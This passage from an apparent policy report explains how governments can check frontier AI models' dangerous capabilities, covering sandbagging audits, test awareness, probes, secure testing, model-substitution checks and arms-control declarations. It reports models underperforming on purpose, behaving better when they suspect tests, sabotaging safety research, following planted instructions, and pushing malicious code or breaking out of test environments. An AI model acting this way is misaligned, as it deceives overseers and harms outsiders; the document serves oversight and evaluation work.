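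Suppose that if a model had a certain ability, good prompting would reveal it 60% of the time and retraining would reveal it 95% of the time. If prompting doesn't reveal the ability, that result is 2.5 times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is present. For retraining, it is 20 times as likely. An official who started out 50% confident that the ability was absent should be about 71% confident after prompting fails to reveal it, or 95% confident after retraining fails to reveal it.

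Those percentages are invented, but testers can estimate the real ones by trying their methods on models they know are hiding abilities. AISI did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. Retraining consistently restored the hidden ability, even with a single correct example of the task, while better prompts didn't do so reliably. Retraining sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so an improvement afterward doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

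For the same reason, officials need to know whether retraining brought out an ability or taught a new one. A model that can break into a network after retraining on 20 worked examples probably had most of the necessary skill already, while one that needs 50,000 may have learned it from the retraining. The difference matters when judging what the released product could do tomorrow, but much less when judging the risk from theft, because a thief could also use 50,000 examples.

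The retraining doesn't have to be expensive, but the testers do have to record how many examples they used, where these came from, how much computing they used and how many training attempts they made. They should also record the model's scores before and after retraining, on tasks that were not among the examples. To confirm that the method works, they should use it on a comparison model known to have the ability.

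The official can then write a finding such as "three specialists with 500 examples and $50,000 of computing could not train this checkpoint to take over the test network". Prompting alone could not support that finding. It is reassuring about criminals with similar means, but a hostile state could spend a thousand times as much. Testers can retrain the checkpoint with 125, 250 and 500 examples to get some idea of what a larger effort would achieve. If the model gets further into the network each time, it might get further still with 1,000.

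OpenAI ran a much more ambitious test of this kind in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company would not be able to stop people from retraining the model, so its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled person could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the work. The researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and trained it for hacking on capture-the-flag exercises.

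The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model below the level the company classed as High risk in both fields. It was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the weights.

The study is stronger evidence than a low score from prompting, because few attackers could retrain a model as well as the company that built it. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to be satisfied if retraining failed to produce dangerous capabilities. Outside experts reviewed its methods, and any government that doubts the result can download the weights and repeat the training. The conclusion also depended on a comparison with the models of 2025. A government that relies on it today should check whether newer tools and training methods can draw more capability from the same weights.

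### Models that anyone can download

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, and CAISI has examined several Chinese ones this way. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Testers also planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, and agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models.

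CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to do well abroad, so an official in a third country might discount a CAISI comparison that favours American models. But the official can check much of the comparison by running the same DeepSeek model from its public weights, which makes it easier to check than most findings about dangerous capabilities.

A government with no access to a new closed model can also test open models to learn roughly what closed models could do half a year ago. AISI found that, on hacking, the leading open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company assures a ministry that its latest model can't carry out an attack that a downloadable model can, the ministry has reason to be sceptical.

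The gap between closed and downloadable models also suggests how long a restriction will remain effective. If the gap holds, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in April would reach downloadable models between August and November. But the estimate covers only hacking, and a company that publishes its weights today may stop doing so.

Even with the weights, a government doesn't know everything about a model. Companies that publish weights mostly keep the training data to themselves, so testers may be unable to tell whether a model solved a task or reproduced an answer from its training data. Someone could also have trained the model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to come across it. Testers can't tell from the weights which safeguards the company adds when it runs the model for customers.

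### When a model recognises a test

Many recent models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and at least some behave better when they do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Apollo worked with OpenAI to edit the model's reasoning partway through its tasks, which an ordinary API wouldn't have allowed. When they removed remarks about being tested, the share of runs with covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

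AISI had the same concern about its own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round, testers placed models partway through a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised interpreting the results cautiously, partly because models were becoming more aware of tests.

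In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the July incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so 1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so 0.3% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did.

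Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI could not confidently attribute the change to better training, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 wrote down that suspicion in only 2% of runs.

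Both explanations could be partly right, since the same training may have made the models more restrained and better at spotting tests. Anthropic also found an improvement in its own simulations, but a much smaller one. Ticong reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI used different scenarios and counted different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. But an official who had seen only AISI's 0.3% would have had far too favorable a view of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that its test doesn't predict how the model behaves in the real world.

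Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack something it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises, but in 89% of them it also wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Its attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people.

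In July, Mythos 5 wrongly described the maintainer it was attacking as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Because of cases like this, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

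Most of this evidence is about what models choose to do. For a ministry that wants to know whether a model can break into a network, the narrower problem is that the model might recognise the test and fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when pushed, but there is much less evidence that models do it unprompted in hacking tests. Retraining can also overcome deliberate failure, so for a ministry with a limited budget that is worried about a low score, it is probably a better use of money than trying to find out whether the model knew it was being tested.

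### Reading a model's internals

Apollo argues that outside testers need access to a model's activations because written reasoning reveals only what the model writes down. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time, while its activations showed signs of unwritten awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. Safety training could widen this gap by making a model less likely to mention tests without making it less aware of them.

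Researchers can read a model's activations with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They record the activations on two sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. They can then apply it to new cases. Developers can also change the activations, which researchers call steering. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

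Steering could help settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. If testers suppressed test awareness in Mythos 5.1 and the model still almost never attacked outsiders, better training would be the more likely explanation for its improvement over Mythos 5. If it instead attacked about as often as Mythos 5, the improvement probably came from recognising the test.

Apollo wants outside testers to get at least raw reasoning, activations, versions with reduced safeguards, and the right to fine-tune. It also thinks a company that steers its models in its own tests should let outside testers do the same. Apollo would benefit from these rules, because it works with the leading developers on tests before release. But its main point doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because a developer measured the difference between 0.8% and 6.5% itself.

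The main objection is that methods for reading a model's internals are immature. Researchers can't easily measure how often a reading is wrong, because nobody has a reliable record of when a model really recognised a test. A probe trained to distinguish tests from ordinary requests may be reacting to the formal style of test questions. Different methods also give different results. In other work by Anthropic, a newer technique that turns activations into text found signs of unwritten test awareness 16% of the time.

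The 43% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 also depends on judgement. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and then a judge, apparently an AI model, scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, Anthropic counts scores of 6 or more, which mean the awareness was connected to something the model did. A stricter or more lenient judge would produce a different percentage from the same transcripts.

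Steering has a similar weakness, because changing a model's activations can disturb more than the intended signal. If a model misbehaves more after an intervention, testers should check whether a random change of the same size has the same effect. They can also practise on an open-weight model they have trained to recognise certain tests, so they know what readings to expect.

This objection is a good reason not to base a finding on a probe alone. It is a weaker reason to refuse access, since outside testers need access to improve or check these methods on advanced models. For now, testers can treat a positive reading as a reason to test further, but a negative reading offers little reassurance because the probe may have missed the signal.

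### Where to run the tests

Developers have good reason to worry about who handles their weights. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no way to take them back once people had copied them.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, then produced a matrix that rates seven kinds of access on eight risks. The ratings below matter most to a government planning to test a model.

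| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| Reading the internals | High | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A "high" rating means the access is a primary route for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. Queries get a medium rating for theft because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, and the experts included staff from AI companies. The study leaves out government regulators, so a ministry can't assume the ratings apply to it unchanged. The ministry may have better security than a small testing company, but it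 is also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

A government has the most freedom when it has the weights on its own computers. It can keep its questions secret, retrain the model as often as it likes and take its time. But the developer has to trust a second organisation with its most valuable asset, and even an experienced testing body can have security problems. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it improved its security. It was able to resume most of its work around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident involved agents misusing the internet, not stolen weights, but a developer would still ask about it before handing over its model.

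If government staff work on the developer's premises, they could read activations and supervise retraining without the weights leaving the site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of the testing team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. But the developer may see every task, so a security service probably couldn't bring its most sensitive ones. The visitors are also likely to have days rather than months, and may depend on the company's engineers to operate unfamiliar tools. A nondisclosure agreement may also limit what they can tell their own ministers, let alone an ally, so they should settle what they can share before the visit.

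Sealed computing environments could in principle prevent the government from copying the model's weights and the developer from seeing the government's test tasks. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. The developer loads the model, the government loads its tasks, and only the results they have agreed to release come out.

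Hurel and colleagues list such environments among the controls they recommend against theft, but testers who can export only a score find it harder to see why a run failed, and may mistake a broken tool for a limit on the model's ability. The protection also depends on the chip, so both sides would need to trust its maker and whoever installed it. Attackers can sometimes infer what a computer is processing from its timing or power use, and Hurel and colleagues include such attacks among the risks of access to the machines that run a model.

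Some of the usual security measures also conflict with a government's need for secrecy. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log testing sessions and review the logs. This helps to catch thieves but could also reveal what a security service asked the model. One compromise is to log how much data leaves the system without recording the questions. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while test results usually take up far less, so an attempt to remove the whole model should be noticeable.

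A government may not need the weights for the most useful of these tests. Some developers can let outsiders fine-tune a model by submitting examples, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The testers can check whether a modest effort brings out a dangerous ability, with less risk of theft than if they could read the model's internals. The examples shouldn't contain secrets, because the developer will see them. The developer will have to turn off any filters that reject dangerous examples, or the test will measure the filters instead of the model.

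## Checking for substituted or undeclared models: the arms-control method

All of these tests, including retraining, examine a model that the developer has supplied. Suppose government specialists spend a month trying to make one checkpoint break into a test network, and fail. The result is of little use to a minister if customers are using a different checkpoint, or if the company's engineers have a stronger, undeclared model. Better hacking tests won't reveal either problem, because the testers don't have those models.

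Governments have faced both problems before. British engineers spent years trying to show that the telecoms software they had inspected was the software in use, and American and Russian inspectors checked each other's lists of nuclear missiles.

### Huawei's source code

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, where specialists looked for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to approve its programme of work, and the centre's staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. They also had Huawei's source code.

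Phone networks run binaries, which are files of machine instructions that Huawei produced from the source code in China. To confirm that it had examined the right source code, the centre itself needed to build each product from that code and compare the result with Huawei's binary. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei had supplied four products for this comparison. The centre could repeat the build of one, but no British operator could use that version, and the centre had not finished validating the others.

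The main obstacle was Huawei's disorderly build process. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly, much as AI checkpoints with the same name do. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But until Huawei fixed the process, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined the code behind the binaries in British networks. Partly for this reason, the board could give the government only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) had still described the risks as "sufficiently mitigated".

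A year later the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The board could now be confident that the centre had inspected those products. But the matching was still a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last.

The centre also found five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in the networks of four British operators. Huawei said that all five came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so the centre could not use other countries' tests. Likewise, a ministry that wants to rely on AISI's findings needs evidence that the institute tested the same checkpoint that is offered in the ministry's country.

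In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules on Huawei, and the NCSC worried that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some Huawei products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that the NCSC advised operators in July to stop buying them. The United States was not part of the inspection arrangement between Britain and Huawei, but its rules disrupted it. It disrupted British inspection of foreign suppliers again in 2026, when it asked AI developers to keep new models from AISI.

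AI models are easier to match in one respect, because a model's weights are a finished file and testers can compare two copies without rebuilding anything. Rebuilding a model from its training data would be impractical, since it would cost about as much as the original training and probably produce slightly different weights.

### Fingerprints and secure hardware

The simplest way to check whether two copies of a model are identical is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A company can therefore give a government the hash of a model without revealing the weights. If testers calculate the hash of the checkpoint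 they test in March, they can check in June whether a file the company shows them is the same one.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar safeguard against an insurance company switching models after passing an audit. At the time of the audit, the company publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't see the model inside, and the company can't later open the envelope to reveal a different one. The paper sets out both properties formally.

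A company could commit to one model file and answer customers with another. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check for this. With every answer, the company also commits to some of the numbers the model computed while producing it. Auditors then pick a few requests at random, and the company has to show that the numbers for those requests fit the model it committed to. The records take up only about a kilobyte per token, so the company can keep them until the audit deadline has passed.

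A stricter check would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a particular answer. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes existing methods as far too slow for a commercial service and turns instead to secure hardware, the same kind of protected chip that could let governments test a model in a sealed environment.

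A secure chip can produce a signed record of what it has loaded, a process called attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware hashes the weights at startup and signs the hash together with a single-use number, so the company can't pass off an old record as a new one. A regulator can check the signature from anywhere.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses hardware to connect a model's test with its later use. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the model's hash. When the company later puts the model into service, the hardware loads only a file with the same hash. Each customer receives a record that links their question and its answer to the model and its test result. With this record, a ministry would not have to take the company's word that customers are using the tested model.

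*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) recommends that the record include the serving code, the filters and the settings that control word choice in the model's output, as well as the weights. For hacking, the most important additions would be the tools and the token budget, since either can determine whether an attack succeeds.

Harmless changes can also make a model fail a hash check. Companies often store weights less precisely to save money, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. In *Attestable Audits*, the hardware can make this change itself and certify that the smaller model came from the original. The government and the company should agree beforehand which other changes require a new test.

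Attestation from one chip also doesn't show what a developer's other chips are running, and a large developer answers customers from many thousands of them. A government could ask for a signed record with each answer, then check answers that ordinary customers have received. It would still have to trust the chip's maker. Most of the relevant chips come from American companies, so a government that worries about Washington's influence over an American developer may also worry about its influence over the chipmaker.

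### Comparing two interfaces

An official without a hash or an attestation can still compare answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes sending the same prompts repeatedly to two interfaces and comparing the answers character by character or token by token. A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, but if answers from different interfaces differ more than answers from the same interface do, the interfaces are probably not serving the same thing.

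With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test typically detected changes such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark about 77% of the time, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. It did better when one model replaced another. Among 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, it detected every swap except some between members of Meta's Llama family, which it caught about three quarters of the time.

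Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published. This doesn't prove that the providers were dishonest, because different settings or a mistake can also change a model's answers.

Some sellers appear to misdescribe what they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to resellers of access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's on two sets of questions. A government that can't get an account with the developer and buys access through a reseller may therefore be testing the wrong model.

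Substitution is harder to detect if a provider uses a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, in which testers run the claimed model on their own computer and measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for that overall shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising, and flags possible substitution if there are more than an honest provider's settings would explain.

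The table gives results for interfaces advertised as serving Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, but which secretly use another model for 10% of answers. Each check used 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Secret substitute | Detection rate with short answers | Detection rate with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
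| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate for ordinary honest Qwen interfaces never exceeded 3.5% with short answers or 0.2% with long ones. But one provider that openly adds its own standing instructions set off the alarm in 79% of checks with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the company what it has changed.

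The test was weakest against the previous release, the case most like two checkpoints of the same model. On short answers it detected the substitution 33% of the time, so a clean result is only about 1.4 times as likely from an honest provider as from one that is substituting. Doubling the requests to 400 raised detection to 62%. On long answers from the developer's platform, however, the test caught the old release at most 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers.

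The test by Mei and colleagues also requires the weights of the claimed model, so a government can't run it alone on a closed model. It can use the method of Gao and colleagues, which requires only the model's answers. For example, officials could compare the interface the developer gives them for testing with an ordinary customer account. If the test version has fewer safeguards, they should expect some differences even on harmless prompts. They can ask the developer to put the finished product on the test interface for a day, but a match would show only that the finished products are the same, not that the version with fewer safeguards has the same weights.

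A company that wants to deceive a government could also recognise the government's prompts and treat them differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says a good audit should keep working when a provider takes such countermeasures. Officials can make this harder by using accounts that don't identify them and prompts that look like everyday requests. They can also save the answers from the week of the hacking tests and repeat the same prompts every month. If the answers change, they should rerun a few of the hardest hacking tests, because comparing text can't show whether the new model is more dangerous.

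### How New START worked

Even if a government confirms that the model it tested is the one in use, the company may have other models it hasn't declared. Arms control offers the most developed method for checking a rival's list. The New START treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two countries kept a detailed database of these weapons and used inspections to confirm its contents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

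Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and how many were on the missiles at each base. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could check on site. The two sides also notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, for example when a missile went into storage. This let each side update its record of the other's forces between declarations.

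Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year: up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (State Department Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Because the hosts didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked discovery if they gave a false number for any of them. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) credits these inspections with both finding and discouraging false declarations.

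Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile but didn't look inside them. They could also count the nuclear weapons on a heavy bomber, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty put no limit on warheads in storage or on short-range nuclear weapons. Russia's advantage in short-range weapons was one of the American complaints about the treaty in 2026. Even an accurate declaration therefore left out many of each country's nuclear weapons.

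### What random checks can find

Suppose a country declares 100 missiles and gives false numbers for five of them. If inspectors check ten at random, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one false entry. They would need to check 45 to have a 95% chance. If they check ten chosen at random from all 100 each year, and the same five entries stay false, their chance of finding at least one reaches 80% after three years.

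These figures apply only to missiles on the list. If the country has hidden another 20, inspectors could check all 100 declared missiles, find every number correct and learn nothing about the hidden ones.

Satellites help detect hidden missiles, and New START banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, argues that the treaty's data and inspections provided essential information unavailable from any other source. For instance, a satellite photograph of a missile silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

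### How the inspections and the treaty ended

The two countries agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to a fact sheet from the security organisation NTI. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but withheld its own data in March and notifications from June.

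New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Without declarations and inspections in the last years of the treaty, the United States could no longer rule out small violations. The State Department could not certify that Russia had complied in 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

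A government that lost access to an AI developer would be in a worse position. Satellites can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't show which models are running there.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, calls a declaration correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing.

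The IAEA learned in Iraq how much this difference matters. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors did not routinely inspect, although they had been visiting the site.

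In response, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries can adopt it in addition to their existing inspection agreements. A country that does so has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. The longer declaration also makes a secret programme harder to hide, because its entries have to be consistent with each other. If a mine produces 100 tonnes of uranium and the country's other facilities account for only 80, inspectors will ask about the other 20.

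The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a country with an ordinary agreement, the agency usually concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It says the same of *all* nuclear material only if the country also has the Additional Protocol in force and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### Models that only a company's staff can use

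AI companies routinely have models that outsiders don't know about. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Companies use the time before releasing a model to improve its performance, make it cheaper to run and train it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and officially released it four months later.

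A model can do harm during this period if an employee misuses it, a foreign state steals it, or it escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Unreleased models can also have important new abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing such models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

The America First Policy Institute points out that the early testing in Executive Order 14409 applies to models a company plans to give to outsiders. The order also lets officials and developers determine whether a model under development is powerful enough to qualify, but doesn't make clear whether the government would test it at that stage. The export controls of June 2026 had a similar gap. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without coming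 under the controls. A few developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model, so outsiders have no product to test.

The institute proposes three ways to close the gap. The administration could extend the voluntary testing to internal models, require companies to hand over any model that beats their previous best, or have them report regularly on their most capable internal models. The reports could include test scores and how much computing power the models use. All three would inform the US government, so an ally would benefit only if Washington shared what it learned. All three also rely on a company to notice that a model has set a new record, which it may miss if it hasn't run the relevant tests.

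### What a declaration of models would need

A government that wants a list it can check could adapt most of New START's methods.

| New START | Equivalent for AI models | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and counting rules | A rule for which checkpoints and training runs the company must list | The company can stay just below the threshold. |
| A unique identifier for each missile and bomber | The hash of each listed checkpoint | Copies share a hash, and a trivial change produces a new one. |
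| Data twice a year | A monthly list with training dates, computing used, test results and who can use each model | The list may be out of date within days. |
| Notifications of movements and changes | A notice when staff start using a new checkpoint or the company retrains a listed one | The government learns only what the company reports. |
| Inspectors choose a missile after the hosts declare every number | Inspectors choose a checkpoint after they receive the list | The check can't reveal unlisted models. |

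Defining what a company must declare would take the most work. A missile is easy to recognise, but a company may save thousands of checkpoints during one training run and never use most of them. The company could list the final checkpoint of every large run, plus any other checkpoint its staff or AI agents use for real tasks. Defining a large run by the amount of computing makes sense because the company knows that figure before it knows what the model can do. However, a small amount of retraining can bring out or add a dangerous skill, so the company should also list any retrained version its staff use.

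For each checkpoint they choose, inspectors could calculate the hash of the stored file, load the model and run a few tasks that the company hasn't seen. The company would have to explain any large differences from the declared scores. This would check whether the list is correct, with the same odds of finding an error as for missiles.

To check whether the list of declared models is complete, inspectors need something they can track the way the IAEA tracks uranium. The best candidate is computing power, because training a large new model takes a great many chips for weeks or months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing, along with its training processes and governance records.

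Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its records assign 120 million to serving customers, 70 million to the training runs on its list and 20 million to small experiments. The chips may have been idle or under repair for the remaining 6 million, or the company may have left a training run off the list. Inspectors can't rely only on the company's labels, because it could record secret training as serving customers. They would need to examine a random sample of jobs and compare the totals with records that others keep, such as chip sales records, electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices.

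Even with good accounts, inspectors would miss small projects. If they can explain 95% of the chip-hours in this example, a hidden run of up to about 11 million chip-hours could fit in the remaining 5%. Using 1,000 chips for a week to retrain an existing model for hacking would take only 168,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the total. The company could also rent chips that the inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could therefore use the accounts to draw a conclusion about large new models, but not about every dangerous version of an old one.

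A ministry with no inspectors can make a simpler check later by comparing the models a company announces with those it declared. If a company announces a model in October and says training ended in July, the model should have been on the August list. Many internal models are released within a few months, so the company would risk exposure each time it left one off. The check doesn't work for models the company never announces.

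Companies would have good reasons to resist listing their unreleased models and training runs. The list would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and an outside government can't offer a similar one in return, as the United States and Russia did for each other. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the list and giving the government only a hash of it each month. In a dispute, the government would still depend on the company to produce the list, but the list would have to match the hash, so the company couldn't quietly add a model afterwards.

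The European Commission could formally demand to know how many internal models a company has, just as it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The company might argue, though, that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in research. Most other governments can only ask for a declaration. If a company refuses, those governments have no basis for assuming that the model they tested is its most capable one.

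## Combining the evidence and writing the finding

A government that can only ask for information still has to reach a conclusion. In this example, a country with a small cyber ministry and no AI testing institute wants to judge the claim that a new model can take over small, weakly defended networks without human help. The country, company, model and numbers are invented.

The ministry has three pieces of evidence. At a briefing, the company played officials a recording of the model taking over a test network. The company's system card reports 6 successes in 20 attempts on that network. An allied institute tested the model through an API with the safeguards off and reports that the model took over a simulated office network in 4 of 10 attempts.

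### Multiplying the ratios

Before they saw any of this evidence, the officials gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. They use odds because they can then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence to update them.

The officials give the briefing a ratio of 2, since most companies can find one good recording. They give the system card a ratio of 3 because it includes failures as well as successes. They give the ally's test a ratio of 10. They think the ally would get such a result 80% of the time if the model could take over real networks of this kind, and 8% of the time if it couldn't. The 8% allows for explanations such as an unusually easy simulated network.

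The recording adds nothing to the system card, because it shows one of the 20 attempts the card reports. Once officials know that six attempts succeeded, they should expect the company to have a recording of a success, whether or not the model could do the same to a real network. The odds are therefore 7.5 to 1. Multiplying all three ratios would wrongly raise them to 15 to 1, or 94%.

| Evidence | Odds if the officials count everything | Odds if they count the shared runs once |
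|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Briefing (ratio 2) | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| System card (ratio 3) | 1.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Ally's test (ratio 10) | 15 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Final probability | 94% | 88% |

The chance that the claim is false has doubled from 6% to 12%. The error grows quickly when many sources repeat each other. Counting five press reports separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 32, even if all five journalists had relied on the same system card.

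To avoid this, officials should estimate each ratio given the earlier evidence. Sources often overlap only partly. If the visitors at the briefing had also picked a new task and watched the model complete it, officials might have given the briefing a ratio of 1.5, even after accounting for the card. Officials can look for overlap by asking which checkpoint, tasks, prompts and runs each source relied on. The ally's test could also overlap with the card, for example if the company supplied the tasks.

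People will also disagree about the starting odds. The card and the ally's test have a combined ratio of 30. With that ratio, a sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 20 would reach a probability of 60%, and a colleague who started at even odds would reach 97%. The ministry should report the starting odds and the combined ratio separately, so that readers can substitute their own odds.

The ratios are also estimates. Officials can reduce bias in them by writing down both probabilities before opening the results, and can then try other values to see how much the final probability changes. Changing the ratio for the ally's test from 10 to 5 would make the final probability 79%, and changing it to 20 would make it 94%.

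### The same file and a different claim

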